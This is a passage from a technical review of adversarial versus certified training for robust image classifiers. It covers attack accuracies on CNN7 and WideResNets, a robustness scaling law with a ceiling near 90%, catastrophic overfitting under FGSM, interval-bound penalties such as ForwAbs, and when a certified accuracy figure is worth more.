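The adversarially trained networks in these comparisons are also far larger than CNN7, so size could explain some of the difference. Mao and colleagues removed the difference in size by training CNN7 with both adversarial and certified methods. The table gives attack accuracies, and "Best certified method" is the method with the highest attack accuracy among the six they tested.

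| Test set and radius | Adversarial (PGD) | Adversarial (EDAC) | Best certified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.6% (TAPS) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.8% | 95.0% | 94.7% (TAPS) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.4% | 72.4% | 67.7% (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.9% | 42.5% | 36.1% (SABR) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.2% | 33.2% | 28.5% (MTL-IBP) |

On the same architecture, certified training is never more than about six points behind adversarial training. It beats PGD training in two rows, though the PGD result at 8/255 looks weak, since De Palma reached 41.6% with PGD on the same architecture. The attacks also differ slightly. AutoAttack tested the adversarially trained networks, while PGD plus a search by a branch-and-bound verifier tested the certified ones. Mao and colleagues consider the two about equally strong.

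Adversarial training leads certified training by six points on CNN7, and the WideResNet-94-16 leads AD-CERT by 37. Most of the larger lead therefore comes from bigger networks and more data, which adversarial training can use and interval training so far mostly can't.

The computation per training step doesn't explain this difference. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as usual, while interval bounds take only about two ordinary passes. The behavior of the loss as a network grows matters more. An attack needs gradients at a handful of single images, and it returns the true loss at one real image, however many layers the network has. That loss doesn't penalize weights whose effects cancel, so a deep network can keep them. Interval bounds, however, loosen with every layer. De Palma, Durand and colleagues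 (2024) report in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that the interval loss is more than ten billion times as large on an untrained 18-layer residual network as on CNN7.

Adversarial training also benefits greatly from generated images. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with 40 steps of PGD. Going from only real CIFAR-10 images to a mixture with 90% generated images raised accuracy under attack from 56.9% to 73.8% and standard accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%.

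Larger models and longer training also improve robustness, and they help most when combined. Under AutoAttack, ViT-B/2 reached 71.3% accuracy after 2,000 epochs and 72.5% after 6,000. The larger ViT-L/2 reached 72.2% after 2,000 epochs and 75.0% after 10,000.

Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy much less than certified training does at the same radius. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same architecture and found that the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. Certified training with MTL-IBP for 8/255 lowers a CNN7's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 37 points.

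### A scaling law with a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far more computation could take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Higher-quality generated images lower both B and E.

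The formula also gives the best way to divide a computing budget between network size and training data. The ideal network size grows as the budget to the power 0.48 and the ideal dataset size as the budget to the power 0.52, so with a hundred times as much computation, the best network has about nine times as many parameters and trains on about eleven times as many images. Earlier work had used networks too large for their training sets. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the previous best network, which had 267 million parameters and used the same amount of training computation.

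Because E is above zero, the law predicts that attack accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 operations, several hundred million times as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network used. They estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 current GPUs.

This prediction is rough because it lies so far beyond the measured range, and the law describes only one family of networks. Wu and colleagues' transformer trained on about as many images as WideResNet-94-16 and did 1.3 points better under AutoAttack, so changing the architecture can shift the curve.

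The ceiling may have more to do with the test than with the networks. Under AutoAttack, WideResNet-94-16 misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images with an average accuracy of about 64%, 25 points lower than on the originals. Assuming they would label all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. Without those 727, the network's accuracy under attack would be 79.5%.

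Three colleagues are a very small sample, and they knew what the study was about. If the result holds, it also affects certified training. Certifying such an image at 8/255 would prove that the network keeps its answer even when the picture has changed to show something else, so 100% certified accuracy would be the wrong goal at this radius. But the 727 images are only about 7% of the test set, so they explain little of the gap between 100% and today's certified accuracy of 36% to 40%.

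### Results that stronger attacks overturned

The main argument for certificates is that past defences have failed. Mao and colleagues point out that many early defences were brittle and that attackers evaded them by adapting to each one. Even AutoAttack, which isn't tailored to any one defence, lowered the measured robust accuracy of 13 published classifiers by more than ten percentage points.

Adversarial training is slow when it runs a ten-step attack on every training image, so researchers have tried FGSM, which takes a single step of full size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. During training with FGSM, the network may suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks while remaining very accurate under FGSM, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

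De Palma and colleagues reproduced this failure with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. At radius 8/255, accuracy under multi-step attacks dropped to almost zero about halfway through the 30 epochs, just as accuracy under FGSM on the training images jumped. At 24/255, accuracy under multi-step attacks was zero by the third epoch. Testing these networks only with FGSM would have made them seem highly robust.

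The failure is closely linked to how curved the loss is inside the ball. A single step follows the gradient at its starting point, which is reliable only if the loss is roughly linear. FGSM always lands on a corner of the ball, so a network can learn to classify the corners correctly and still fail at points between them.

Defenders of adversarial training can reply that good tests now catch such failures. Bartoldson and colleagues' networks typically score only about one point higher against 40 steps of PGD than against AutoAttack, so AutoAttack's more varied attacks find few adversarial examples that PGD misses. Automated warnings are also improving. In *Auto-ART* (2026), a check for networks that mask their gradients from attacks detected 11 of 12 known cases. Agreement between attacks is still weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because most attacks follow the same gradients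 and can miss the same adversarial examples.

There is little evidence from attacks other than AutoAttack. RobustBench also lists a lower accuracy when another evaluation finds one. For one residual network from 2021, the extra evaluation lowered the figure only from 58.63% to 58.50%.

The robustness reported for MeanSparse may be too high. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, although the MeanSparse version has a higher AutoAttack accuracy. A later attack that lowered the MeanSparse figure would explain the order. The operation MeanSparse adds is also flat near each channel's average, so its gradient there is zero, and gradient-based attacks may overestimate the network's robustness. For now, 73.7% is a safer figure for WideResNets than 75.3%.

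### Using interval bounds to resist attacks

Interval bounds cover every point in the perturbation ball, so a network can't satisfy them by classifying only the corners correctly. De Palma and colleagues tested whether certified-training losses could prevent catastrophic overfitting and raise accuracy under attack, whether or not a verifier could then prove the network robust.

They added three losses to single-step attacks. MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP are the mixtures of attack loss and interval loss described earlier. The third, ForwAbs, is a new and simpler penalty on the width of the bounds. It starts with a width of 2ε for every input value and multiplies the widths by the absolute weights of each layer in turn, ignoring the ReLUs. The penalty is the total width at the output times a constant. For the earlier network that computes x − 0.5x, the width is 2ε at each hidden neuron and 2ε + 0.5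 × 2ε = 3ε at the output. ForwAbs takes one extra pass through the network, while interval bounds take two.

With the right settings, all three losses prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10, even with plain FGSM at 24/255. The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for CNN7 networks trained for longer (160 epochs), averaged over five runs. N-FGSM is a single-step attack that starts from a randomly shifted image, which makes catastrophic overfitting less likely.

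| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.9% | 17.6% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 6.2% |
| intervals only (IBP) | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% |

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 24/255, pure interval training withstood attacks better than ten-step adversarial training. Interval bounds alone proved 16.6% of the images robust, nearly all of those that survived the attacks. At 16/255, interval training's lead was within the variation between runs, and at 8/255 it was almost 11 percentage points behind.

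Certified training's win at 24/255 has little practical value, since a network that always gives the same answer would score 10%. But it does show that multi-step adversarial training loses its advantage over certified training in resisting attacks when the radius is large for the network and the task.

Exp-IBP beat five-step PGD training at all three CIFAR-10 radii. ForwAbs narrowly did so at 8/255, the usual radius, but its networks there had an interval-certified accuracy of zero. So a small penalty on the bounds can make a network slightly harder to attack without making it easier to prove robust by intervals.

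The benefits shrank on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the penalties prevented the collapse, but the networks still did worse than those given multi-step training. The penalties also did worse on the 18-layer residual network than on CNN7, except at the largest radius. On photographs of house numbers, MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting at radius 12/255, while N-FGSM alone did not. De Palma and colleagues conclude that current certified training has severe limitations as a defence on harder datasets.

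### Changes that training didn't cover

Real attacks and camera distortions aren't limited to the perturbation ball used in training. The robustness of adversarially trained networks can vary widely between norms. *Auto-ART* tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across norms. The gap depends on the radius chosen for each norm as well as on the networks.

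Changing a network's architecture can make it more robust to attacks it wasn't trained against. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutions made networks trained for ℓ∞ more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. The gain was even larger against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which weren't used in training.

A certificate's coverage is easier to state. A proof in ℓ∞ covers every change inside the box, regardless of the norm used to measure the change, but guarantees nothing outside the box. The model's owner can rerun the verifier at a larger radius.

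Neither kind of training is likely to resist attacks well at much larger radii. In De Palma and colleagues' table, the accuracy under attack of networks trained with ten-step PGD fell from 40.1% at 8/255 to 15.1% at 24/255, even though each network was trained for the radius at which it was tested. A network trained for 8/255 would be unlikely to do better at 24/255.

Blur, noise and changes in lighting usually fall outside the ball. Mao and colleagues tested their digit networks on MNIST-C, which applies 15 such corruptions, and measured accuracy on corrupted images as a share of standard accuracy. Certified training greatly improved results on some corruptions and made them much worse on others. It did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges and worse on images with an added stripe. Both failed on images with changed brightness, although ordinary training handled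 them. The networks with the highest certified accuracy weren't consistently better on corrupted images. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

Dividing by standard accuracy also favors networks with low standard accuracy. Suppose a corruption leaves a certified CIFAR-10 network at its standard accuracy of 54% but lowers an ordinary network from 91% to 64%. The certified network scores 100% on this measure and the ordinary one 70%, even though the ordinary network classifies more of the corrupted images correctly.

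### When a lower proved figure is worth more

De Palma and colleagues accept that withstanding strong attacks is enough for many practical uses, but doubt it is enough for safety-critical ones. In those, the value of a proof depends on how far an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack would have to fall before it was lower than the proven accuracy of a network with certified training.

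On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an undiscovered attack would have to break about 45% of the images on which WideResNet-94-16 withstands AutoAttack to bring its accuracy below SortNet's 40.4%. Nothing in the record of well-tested adversarial training suggests a drop that large. SortNet also misclassifies 45% of unperturbed images, which would make it a poor choice for a safety-critical task.

The comparison is closer at 2/255. De Palma's adversarially trained CNN7 withstands AutoAttack on 73.3% of the images, and the certified one has proofs for 64.4%. A stronger attack would erase that lead if it broke about 12% of the surviving images, though the threshold would be higher for a much larger adversarially trained network. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Mao and colleagues certified 94.0% of the images for their best network, while their best adversarially trained one withstood attacks on 95.0%. A new attack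 that broke little more than 1% of the surviving images would reverse the order, so the proof is clearly worth the small difference here.

A verifier can also be useful after deployment, because it can prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a ball without being given the correct answer. Suppose an attacker has changed an image by at most ε. The original lies within ε of the altered version, so a proof for the ball of radius ε around the altered image guarantees that the network would have given the original the same answer. The system could act on predictions with a proof and pass the rest to a person. The proof wouldn't show that the answer is right, and the verifier would have to finish in time. Interval bounds take a fraction of a second, but branch and bound can take minutes. With today's verifiers, a system using a large adversarially trained network would pass almost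 every image to a person.
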